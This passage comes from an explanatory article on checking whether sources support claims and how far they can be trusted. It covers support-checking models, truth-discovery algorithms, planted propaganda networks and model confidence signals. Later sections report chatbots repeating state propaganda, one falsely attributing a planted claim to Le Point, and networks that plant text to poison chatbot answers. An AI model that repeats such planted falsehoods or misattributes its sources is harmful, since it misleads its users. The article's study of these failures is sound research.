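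3. GPT-4 writes a passage containing all these sentences. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the passage again with one sentence missing. If what remains no longer supports the fact, the new passage goes into the training data as one that does not support the claim.
5. The researchers also pair each passage with parts of the claim. A passage without the year of Marley's death still supports "The museum is in Kingston".

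The model therefore receives the same claim with nearly identical passages and opposite labels, so it can't rely on matching words. A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a stretch of text in one sentence, and the researchers then delete the text's sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 check which of the summary's facts the remaining text no longer supports.

These methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. In the table below, the value of the new data is clearest when comparing the two versions of the same base model, Flan-T5 Large. The costs are for checking the whole test set, using a rented processor for the small models and OpenAI's paid service for GPT-4.

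| Checker, 2024 | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment classifier | 11 billion | 61.0 | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 Large, ANLI only | 770 million | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 Large) | 770 million | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 75.3 | $107 |

MiniCheck's output is also a number between 0 and 1, and its makers accept a claim when the number exceeds 0.5. They note that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes little. A score of 0.97 may therefore be less informative than it seems.

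### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job with written instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave GPT-4o a sentence and the passage it cited, and asked for "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". To get a graded score, one can ask for a 1 or a 0 and read the probabilities that the model gives to those two tokens:

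score = p("1") / (p("1") + p("0"))

Worked examples in the instructions help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) added nine and raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 85.4 to 88.7 on a test set they had cleaned of doubtful labels. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F measure from the CLEF exercise for supported claims and for unsupported claims.

By the end of 2025, small models had caught up again. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, a collection of claims that can only be checked using facts from several Wikipedia articles. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter model, also called FaithLens, on verdicts and explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

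| Checker, December 2025 | Macro-F1 | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied on accuracy, with a gap of only a few claims, but FaithLens costs less than a hundredth as much. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 figures because the measure, the test claims and the version of MiniCheck are all different. FaithLens gives a verdict and an explanation but no rating, so it is less useful to someone who wants one.

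### Judging whole answers: FACTS Grounding

Scores are much lower when a judge has to give one verdict on a long answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, Google's test of whether language models keep to a given document, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. Without the second condition, a model could score well by writing little more than "The company faced challenges."

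Other language models do the judging. In the second version, from December 2025, Google kept the prompts but replaced the judges, after comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. People had accepted 252 of these and rejected 68. The precision and recall in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) imply the following counts:

| Judge | Accepted, of 320 | Good responses rejected, of 252 | Bad responses caught, of 68 |
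|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old judge and instructions) | 307 | 3 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 245 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 (new) | 205 | 69 | 46 |

A program that accepted every response would have agreed with the human ratings 79 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72 per cent for GPT-5. Google reasonably chose the two models anyway, because they caught far more of the bad responses. Their macro-F1 was about 65, but people had accepted more than half of the responses that each model rejected.

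The choice of judge also affects leaderboard scores. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives Gemini 2.0 Flash the leading score on the first version, 83.6 per cent. On the second, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the much newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0 per cent, GPT-5 at 69.6 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1. The new judges were stricter. On the same 320 responses, the three old judges accepted 86 per cent on average and the two new ones 70 per cent, so the lower scores do not show that models had got worse at keeping to documents.

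### Where checkers go wrong

Claims are still hard to check when the evidence is spread out, especially for small models. MiniCheck scores a claim against one document at a time and keeps the highest score, so it can miss support that depends on combining two documents. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version did about as well as much larger models on ordinary claims but scored 59 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, where o1 scored 75. They then trained a model of similar size with 25,000 artificial claims that each drew on several Wikipedia articles. Its score rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, so part of the weakness came from the training data.

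A text can also contain the words of an answer without supporting it. Tang, Laban and Durrett give the example of a broadcast in which one speaker says that airlines will call weather and labour problems "out of their control". The other replies, "Weather, I understand", but rejects the excuse about labour. A machine-written summary says that airlines blame both and that "experts disagree". All the important words in the summary have a match in the text, but the text does not support the claim that experts disagree about the weather. The first speaker was only reporting what airlines would say, and the second accepted the weather excuse.

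Even large models make mistakes over small differences in wording. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o confused police with security specialists and sometimes missed the end of a sentence. It also labelled sentences as having "partial support" when they only shared a theme with the passage.

In other cases the right verdict is unclear. If a text gives a figure of 1,000.3 and the claim gives 1,000, the answer depends on how much precision the context requires. If the text uses "Red Devils" and the claim uses "United", a football fan will see that both mean Manchester United, but a reader who doesn't know this may reject the claim. The AIS raters accepted an answer about the charity work of the singer John Mayer based on a passage that mostly used only his surname, but two of the paper's authors, working as expert raters, did not.

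### How far people agree

Rashkin and colleagues used nine trained raters and had five judge each example. Two raters gave the same verdict on support 88 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The raters agreed with experts less often, on 86 per cent of news summaries and 78 per cent of conversational answers, and tended to be more lenient than the experts were.

Raw agreement can flatter, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

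κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) reports that an automatic judge for a related task agreed with human assessors 86.7 per cent of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.50. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 73 per cent.

Support judgments were less consistent at TREC, whose 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation evaluated answers from 45 systems. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o independently labelled 6,742 sentences, each paired with the first passage it cited. There were three possible labels, and the assessors and GPT-4o chose the same one for 56 per cent of the sentences. Kappa, calculated from the totals for each label, is about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o. On other topics, the assessors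 saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent, perhaps partly because they deferred to the label they saw.

Some of the disagreements came from the assessors' mistakes rather than GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of them without seeing the earlier labels. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the assessor 31 per cent. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. As at TREC in 2002, the labels were good enough for comparing systems. Rankings based on GPT-4o's labels and on the assessors' labels correlated at 0.79 or more (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order), because errors on single sentences partly cancel out over a whole run.

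Automatic judging looked less promising in the 2025 track, where programs judged whether passages were relevant to a question, a looser relation than support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 between the best programs and human assessors.

People also depart from their own rule when they rate whole summaries. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so its verdict should equal the lowest verdict on any of its sentences. To test whether human ratings follow this rule, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four collections. The researchers then compared the human verdict on each summary with the minimum and the mean of the sentence verdicts. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported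 one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

In two collections, human verdicts correlated better with the mean sentence score than with the minimum for all five models. In the largest collection, with 20,000 summaries, the strongest model's correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. In the other two collections, the mean correlated better for three of the five models. Model mistakes could produce this pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the mean only a little. The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and found every model's error rate low enough to rule out this explanation. They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had accepted, and found that 61 were unsupported.

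### What rater disagreement does to a checker's score

A checker's reported accuracy is its agreement with human labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose that a fraction e of the labels is wrong, that the checker is right with probability a, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers the cases in which the checker and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. Seo and colleagues found that at least 6.7 per cent of the labels in their sample of 1,749 claims were wrong. At that rate, a perfect checker would score 93.3 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 84.6 per cent. Another 9.1 per cent of the claims were ambiguous. If the labels on those are no better than random, a perfect checker would score about 89 per cent.

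A checker can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If two raters err independently at the same rate, e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 89 per cent of the time, each is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and a perfect checker would match either of them about 94 per cent of the time.

Wrong labels can also put checkers in the wrong order. Before Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck scored 73.4 and ranked second of nine, ahead of o1 at 72.7. Afterwards, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck ranked fifth with 81.2. The correction probably favours large language models somewhat, because the researchers inspected only claims for which such a model's answer differed from the label and its reasons were plausible. But the model was clearly wrong on only 68 of the 344 claims they inspected.

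The formula fails when raters make the same errors, as they seem to when they average across a response's sentences. Their high agreement then hides these errors, and a strict checker scores lower for finding real mistakes. This may explain some of the 69 responses that GPT-5 rejected and people accepted in the FACTS test. AlignScore benefits from the raters' habit because it averages too. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* attributes the advantage of averaging over taking the lowest score to noise in the sentence scores, but the human labels may be part of the reason.

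## How much should a supporting source be believed?

After checking that a source supports a claim, readers still need to know how likely the claim is to be true given that support. They can guess this for a newspaper they know, but for most pages that a search returns, they have no track record to go by. Often the only other evidence is whether different sources agree.

### What agreement is worth

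Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time asserts it. The odds that it is true are then 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. If a second source with the same record also asserts the claim, and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. But if the second source copied the first, it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so its agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 0.80.

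Partial copying falls in between. If the second source copies with probability c and otherwise finds out for itself, its agreement multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

With c = 0.5 this factor is 1.5, so the odds are 6 to 1 and the probability is 0.86.

These figures are for a yes-or-no claim, where two sources that are both wrong necessarily agree. Two sources that are wrong about a year will usually give different years, so agreement counts for more. Say there are eleven possible years, all equally likely at first, and a source that errs picks any of the ten wrong ones with equal chance. One source that is right 80 per cent of the time still gives 0.80. Two that independently give the same year are right with probability

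0.8² / (0.8² + 10 × 0.02²) = 0.64 / 0.644 = 0.994

Even sources that are usually wrong can be convincing when they agree. If two independent sources are each right 40 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, then an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 10 × 0.06²), or 0.82.

The best-known general result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group whose members answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. At a probability of 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of 3, 75 per cent in a group of 11 and 98 per cent in a group of 101. At 0.4, the majority's chance falls towards 0 as the group grows, and is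 2 per cent in a group of 101.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, prove that when a question has many possible answers, the answer given by the most sources is the most likely to be true, provided each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. A source can meet this condition even if it is right less than half the time. The proof assumes that the sources are independent and equally accurate, and that their errors are spread evenly over the false answers.

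Without that last assumption, voting can fail even if no source copies another. If the sources that are right 40 per cent of the time make 70 per cent of their errors by giving the same wrong year, perhaps the year of an official ceremony, then each source gives that year 42 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent. Adding more sources makes the wrong year more likely to win the vote.

All of this assumes that the reliability of the sources is known. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), treat it as uncertain. In their model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and picks an answer at random. Suppose that a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a question has ten equally likely answers. One source's answer is then true with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If a second, independent source gives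 the same answer, that probability rises to 0.93. The agreement also raises the probability that the first source is reliable, from 0.50 to 0.85.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Truth discovery methods use this evidence on a large scale, comparing many sources that answer many of the same questions, usually without any answers marked as right or wrong. They rate each claim by how good its sources are, and rate each source in turn by how credible its claims are.

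Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published an early example, TruthFinder, in 2007. It starts by giving every source the same trust t, such as 0.9, and then repeats these steps:

1. Turn each source's trust into a weight, τ = −ln(1 − t).
2. Add up the weights of all the sources that make a claim. The sum is the claim's score, σ.
3. Adjust the score for the other answers to the same question, adding a fraction of the score of similar answers and subtracting a fraction of the score of conflicting ones. This gives σ*.
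4. Calculate the confidence in the claim, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3σ*)).
5. Set each source's trust to the average confidence in its claims.

Here is an example with three invented sources. A guidebook and a newspaper give 1986 as the Marley museum's opening year, and a blog gives 1987. The guidebook gives nine as the number of rooms on the tour, the blog gives twelve, and the newspaper gives no number. Suppose that in step 3 each answer loses half of its rival's score. In the first round every source has a weight of −ln(0.1) = 2.30, so 1986 gets 4.61 − 1.15 = 3.45 and 1987 gets 2.30 − 2.30 = 0.

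| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in 1986 | | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in 1987 | | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Confidence in nine rooms | | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Confidence in twelve rooms | | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the guidebook | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Trust in the newspaper | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Trust in the blog | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A simple vote on the rooms is tied, with one source on each side. TruthFinder breaks the tie in the second round by giving the guidebook more weight on the rooms, because the newspaper gives the same date as the guidebook.

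The confidences rank the answers, but they aren't probabilities. Those for 1986 and 1987 add up to 1.12, although at most one of the two years can be right. This happens because the first two steps ignore sources that give other answers. If sources erred independently, e^(−σ) would be the chance that every source behind a claim is wrong, and this chance shrinks very fast as sources are added. The 0.3 in step 4 is meant to damp this effect. On a collection of bookshop listings, Dong and colleagues found that a version of TruthFinder with the damping, but without the adjustment for similar answers, estimated the shops' average accuracy at 0.91. The average was 0.54 when they checked the shops against the book covers.

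### Who copied whom

Damping treats all sources alike, whether or not they copy from others. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false stories that spread from site to site, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. Websites rarely disclose copying, so a program has to infer it from the content.

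Dong and colleagues infer it from shared mistakes. Two good independent sources will often agree on the truth, but they will seldom make the same error. Let ε be the error rate, n the number of false answers to each question, and c the share of its answers that a copier takes from its source. For two independent sources,

P(same true answer) = (1 − ε)² and P(same false answer) = ε² / n

If one of them copies, these become

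P(same true answer) = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² and P(same false answer) = cε + (1 − c)ε² / n

The researchers' settings for the bookshops were ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, which give:

| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | ÷ 5 |

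Before any answers are seen, the probability of copying is set at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose two shops agree on four books and differ on one. If all four shared answers are true, each multiplies the odds by 1.2, and the disagreement divides them by 5. The odds of copying are then 0.25 × 1.2⁴ / 5, which is a probability of 0.09. If one of the four is false, the probability is 0.97.

A suspected copier then gets only part of a vote. Each source's vote is the product of 1 − c × P(copying) for every source already counted. If three sources agree, c is 0.8, and the probability of copying between each pair is 0.4, the total is 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes instead of 3.

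This method is also circular, because the program needs the true answers to identify which shared answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copied from it with some changes, so a simple vote gets three employers wrong. The program initially gives a high probability of copying between the first two sources as well (0.87), because they share three answers. Once the votes are adjusted, those three answers come out as true and the probability falls to 0.18, while it stays high among the other three sources. After eleven rounds in which the program also estimates each source's accuracy, it has every employer right. Its accuracy estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, and the real figures are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4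 and 0.2.

The bookshop test was harder. It had 877 online shops and 24,364 listings, and the task was to find the authors of each book. A listing counted as wrong if it left out an author or changed the order. The researchers checked 100 books against their covers:

| Method | Books right, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| TruthFinder | 83 |
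| Discounting copies, ignoring accuracy | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, and treating similar author lists as partial agreement | 89 |

A difference of a few books would change the ranking of the better methods. The gain over simple voting is more certain, because the researchers also looked up all 143 books on which the vote and the method in the fifth row disagreed. The method was right on 119 of them and the vote on 15.

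How often a shop was copied was a poor guide to its accuracy. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most had an average estimated accuracy of 0.75, and a simple vote among those ten got only 58 per cent of the books right.

### Scoring the web

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery at the scale of the web. At Google, 16 programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, each consisting of a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The programs introduced many more errors than the pages contained, so anyone who blamed the pages for the programs' errors would distrust good sites.

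The researchers therefore estimated two things separately: whether a page really contains a fact, and whether the fact is true. This is the distinction between support and truth again. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't give it. Five programs read these pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A model that treats each pairing of a program and a page as one source sees a tie. The two-layer model notices that three of the programs mostly agree with one another, discounts the other two, and recovers what the pages contain. It then weighs the pages. A page of accuracy A has the weight

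ln(nA / (1 − A))

If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false values, each page multiplies the odds of the value it supports by 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. With four pages supporting "USA" and two supporting the same alternative, the probability of "USA" is 0.995. That is high for six mediocre pages, and it depends on the pages being independent.

The researchers scored every page from which the programs had correctly extracted at least five facts, which came to 119 million pages on 5.6 million websites. Just over half of the sites scored above 0.8. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

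The researchers also manually examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films can score very high by stating that each film is in Hindi, but that is no reason to believe its other claims. The scores also did not account for copying, because the methods for detecting it were too slow for billions of pages.

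### Answers in ordinary sentences

A program can directly compare short values such as employers and nationalities. Free text needs more preparation, because two answers can partly agree or use different words for the same thing. For example, one person might list the symptoms of flu as "cough and chills" and another as "fever, exhausted". Both answers are correct but incomplete, and a method that compares whole answers would treat them as conflicting.

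*TextTruth* (Zhang, Li et al., 2018) breaks such answers into keywords and groups those with similar meanings, so that "tired" and "exhausted" both count towards fatigue. It then estimates whether each group belongs to the true answer, and what share of the true groups and of the false groups each person's answers include. Both shares are low for someone who mentions only what is certain and high for someone who lists everything, so together they describe a source better than a single accuracy figure could.

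On two websites where people answer each other's computing questions, TextTruth picked the best answer 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the best rival method. However, the "best" answer was the one with the most user votes, which is again a measure of popularity. TextTruth also beat its rivals in a third test, which used exam answers that two people had marked. Its obvious weakness is that it rates an answer by the number of its keywords that fall in true groups, without looking at how the sentence connects them, so "A tree has a root" and "A tree has no root" would get the same score.

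A support checker examines the connection between a source and a claim. *Evidence-based Trustworthiness* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2019) presents a family of models for cases where a language program has to infer the claim from evidence that sources provide. The models jointly estimate the sources' trustworthiness and the claims' credibility, allowing for the program's mistakes. They extend to free text the principle behind Knowledge-Based Trust, that a program's misreading shouldn't damage a source's reputation.

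### Does the majority simply win?

A common objection to truth discovery is that it amounts to a majority vote. The first round gives the most credit to the majority's answers, so the sources that gave them gain trust and carry even more weight in the next round. The method would then treat a large group of sources that are wrong in the same way as experts.

In one simulation, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava created up to 100 sources, 80 per cent of them copiers. Weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a simple vote, because the copiers confirmed one another. Checking for copying solved the problem in most cases. But when ten independent sources were each wrong 90 per cent of the time, they rarely agreed, and an answer repeated by nine copiers could win even though the program had detected the copying.

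Defenders of the method can reply that a minority with a good record sometimes wins. Using the weights above, a source that is right 95 per cent of the time outweighs seven that are right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. With ten possible false answers, however, two of the weaker sources are enough to outweigh it, because they would be unlikely to agree on a wrong answer by chance. The method therefore gives a small majority the most weight on questions with many possible false answers, where a shared mistake does the most damage.

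A better reply is to check sources against outside facts. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database, to set the starting accuracy of each source instead of giving them all 0.8. This reduced the average squared error of their two-layer model from 0.105 to 0.054. Without Freebase, going from one layer to two had only reduced the error from 0.131 to 0.105. Part of the gain may have come from using test answers that were also from Freebase. But an improvement makes sense, because a few hundred known answers can expose a consistently wrong group of sources, which counting within the group cannot do.

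Known answers are scarce, which also makes it hard to say which method is best. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve methods and found that testing them on a small set of known answers biases the results. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every case and propose combining several.

### How language models treat their sources

A language model with a search step faces the same problem with much less evidence. It has only a handful of passages about one question, so it can't look for mistakes that sources share across hundreds of other questions.

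Early results were discouraging. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions. A page's influence on the models' answers depended mainly on how closely it matched the question. Features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, describes a popular chatbot that denied the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons after its search returned a page from Syrian state news.

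Schlichtkrull's remedy is to give the model a background check on the source, a short note on who owns and funds an outlet, what its leanings are and which fact-checks it has failed. He collected 6,709 of these notes from Media Bias / Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and had 11 researchers judge their effect on questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation. The notes helped people assess the documents, and models gave better answers with them. Writing the notes automatically was much harder. GPT-3.5 reproduced 23 per cent of the facts in the volunteers' notes from memory and 26 per cent using Google. The measure is strict, since a volunteer's note compared with itself scored only 84 per cent. Automatic notes would be most useful for outlets that the volunteers haven't covered, which are presumably also the hardest to find out about.

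Another approach is to give each passage a numerical weight. Reliability-Aware RAG, which Jeongyeon Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts many questions to every source, estimates the sources' reliability by comparing the answers, as truth discovery does, and then lets the more reliable ones count for more. Knowledge-Based Trust already contains a suitable formula. It multiplies the weight of a page by the probability that the page contains the claim, and a support checker could provide that probability:

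weight of a passage = P(supported) × ln(nA / (1 − A))

Suppose that a newspaper with an accuracy of 0.9 supports 1986 with a support score of 0.9, and that two blogs, each with an accuracy of 0.6, support 1987 with scores of 0.95. With ten possible false years, the newspaper's weight is 4.05 and the blogs' weights add up to 5.15, so 1987 has a probability of 0.72. If one blog copied the other, only one of them should count, and 1986 has a probability of 0.72 instead. The support scores and accuracies are the same in both cases, so a system can't use them alone to choose between the answers.

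### Planted texts and repeated texts

Some websites copy a false story out of laziness, but others repeat it on purpose so that it will turn up in searches and chatbots' answers. The Daily Declaration (2025) relays an estimate that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, publishes more than 10,000 articles a day. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported in September that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims about the news had doubled in a year, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Over that year, developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions.

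More recent results are better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to the main search engines.

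An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. NPR then compared them with ordinary search, counting only failures to challenge the story at all. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, unlike Microsoft Bing's.

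All 30 questions were about false stories, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore measures whether a chatbot rejects false stories, not whether it can tell them from true ones. A refusal can also look like a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese ones often declined to answer.

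AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a think tank's finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 per cent of responses about world conflicts. But an answer can cite a state outlet to contradict it, and NPR found that AI answers mostly cited such outlets about as often as search results linked to them. These citations are still a warning sign, because in NPR's test state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than where it succeeded.

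The chatbots' success probably depends on somebody having published a correction. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Lawfare makes the same point about obscure subjects, where a few unreliable pages can determine the answer. The invented hot-dog contest was an extreme case because no other page had any reason to mention it.

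A planted story can also be falsely attributed to a reputable source. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that imitated it, which pro-Russian sites had spread. A system that weighted the claim by Le Point's record would have made the error worse.

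In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated deliberate falsification. They started with 25 honest sources, only five of them independent, and added falsifiers until the program accepted a false answer. When the falsifiers copied one another on every question, even 1,000 of them could not change a single answer, because the program detected the copying. Six could change one answer when they copied only half of their other answers and made up the rest. Four could do so when they copied 80 per cent of their other answers from a source that was right about everything except the lie. But this last group needed more than 700 members to change five answers.

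Language models make it easier to disguise copies of a claim as independent sources. NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site publishes more because propagandists now write with AI. A model can reword one false story a hundred ways and surround it with accurate material, so a program that looks for copied text or shared mistakes will find little. Sources can also lose their independence without anyone intending to deceive. Two honest publishers who ask the same model the same question may print the same wrong date, though neither has seen the other's page. If a search engine then returns both pages to another model, that model has two sources that agree on the wrong date.

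The number of pages making a claim is almost worthless as evidence when the pages are not independent. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president with a false claim from AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites in a single network. If all 13 sites carried the claim, and a system treated each as an independent source that is right 80 per cent of the time, it would calculate odds of 4¹³, or 67 million to 1, that the claim was true. Counting them as one source gives odds of 4 to 1, which is still far too high for a network of fake sites. In NPR's test, when asked about the petition, ChatGPT looked for the origin of the figures instead of counting the pages that gave them. It replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

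## What does a model's own confidence show?

A language model that answers from memory gives the reader no passage to check and no publisher to judge, but it still leaves some evidence. It computed a probability for every token it wrote, it may answer differently if someone repeats the question, and it will usually say how sure it is if asked. Researchers have built five main signals from this evidence:

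| Signal | What it needs | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra question |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and an entailment classifier | Five to fifteen more answers |
| Internal-state classifier | The model's weights, and answers marked right or wrong | Almost none after training |

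### The probability of the words

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

No factor exceeds 1, so long answers score lower than short ones. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, while ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. The usual correction takes the geometric mean:

length-corrected probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

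The two answers now get 0.71 and 0.90. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence saying that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. If it gives the year a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99, the corrected score is still 0.88.

Both versions also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, yet a model splits probability between them. When the researchers listed the possible answers and had the model reply with a letter, the probabilities of their largest models were well calibrated, but most questions come without such a list.

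A model's answer probability can also mislead when the model reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a high answer probability pointed to a right answer with reasoning off and to a wrong one with reasoning on. Such a model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final version, so the probability may mostly reflect how reliably the model copies that answer from its reasoning. That would explain why the probability is uninformative, but it explains less well why a high probability would point to a wrong answer.

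Rare names cause trouble too, because they lower the probability of any sentence that contains them, true or false. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to cancel this effect by scoring the same claim twice, once after "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same words with "false". With L tokens in the claim,

E = (1/L) × [ln p(claim after "true") − ln p(claim after "false")]

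rating = 1 / (1 + e^−(E + α))

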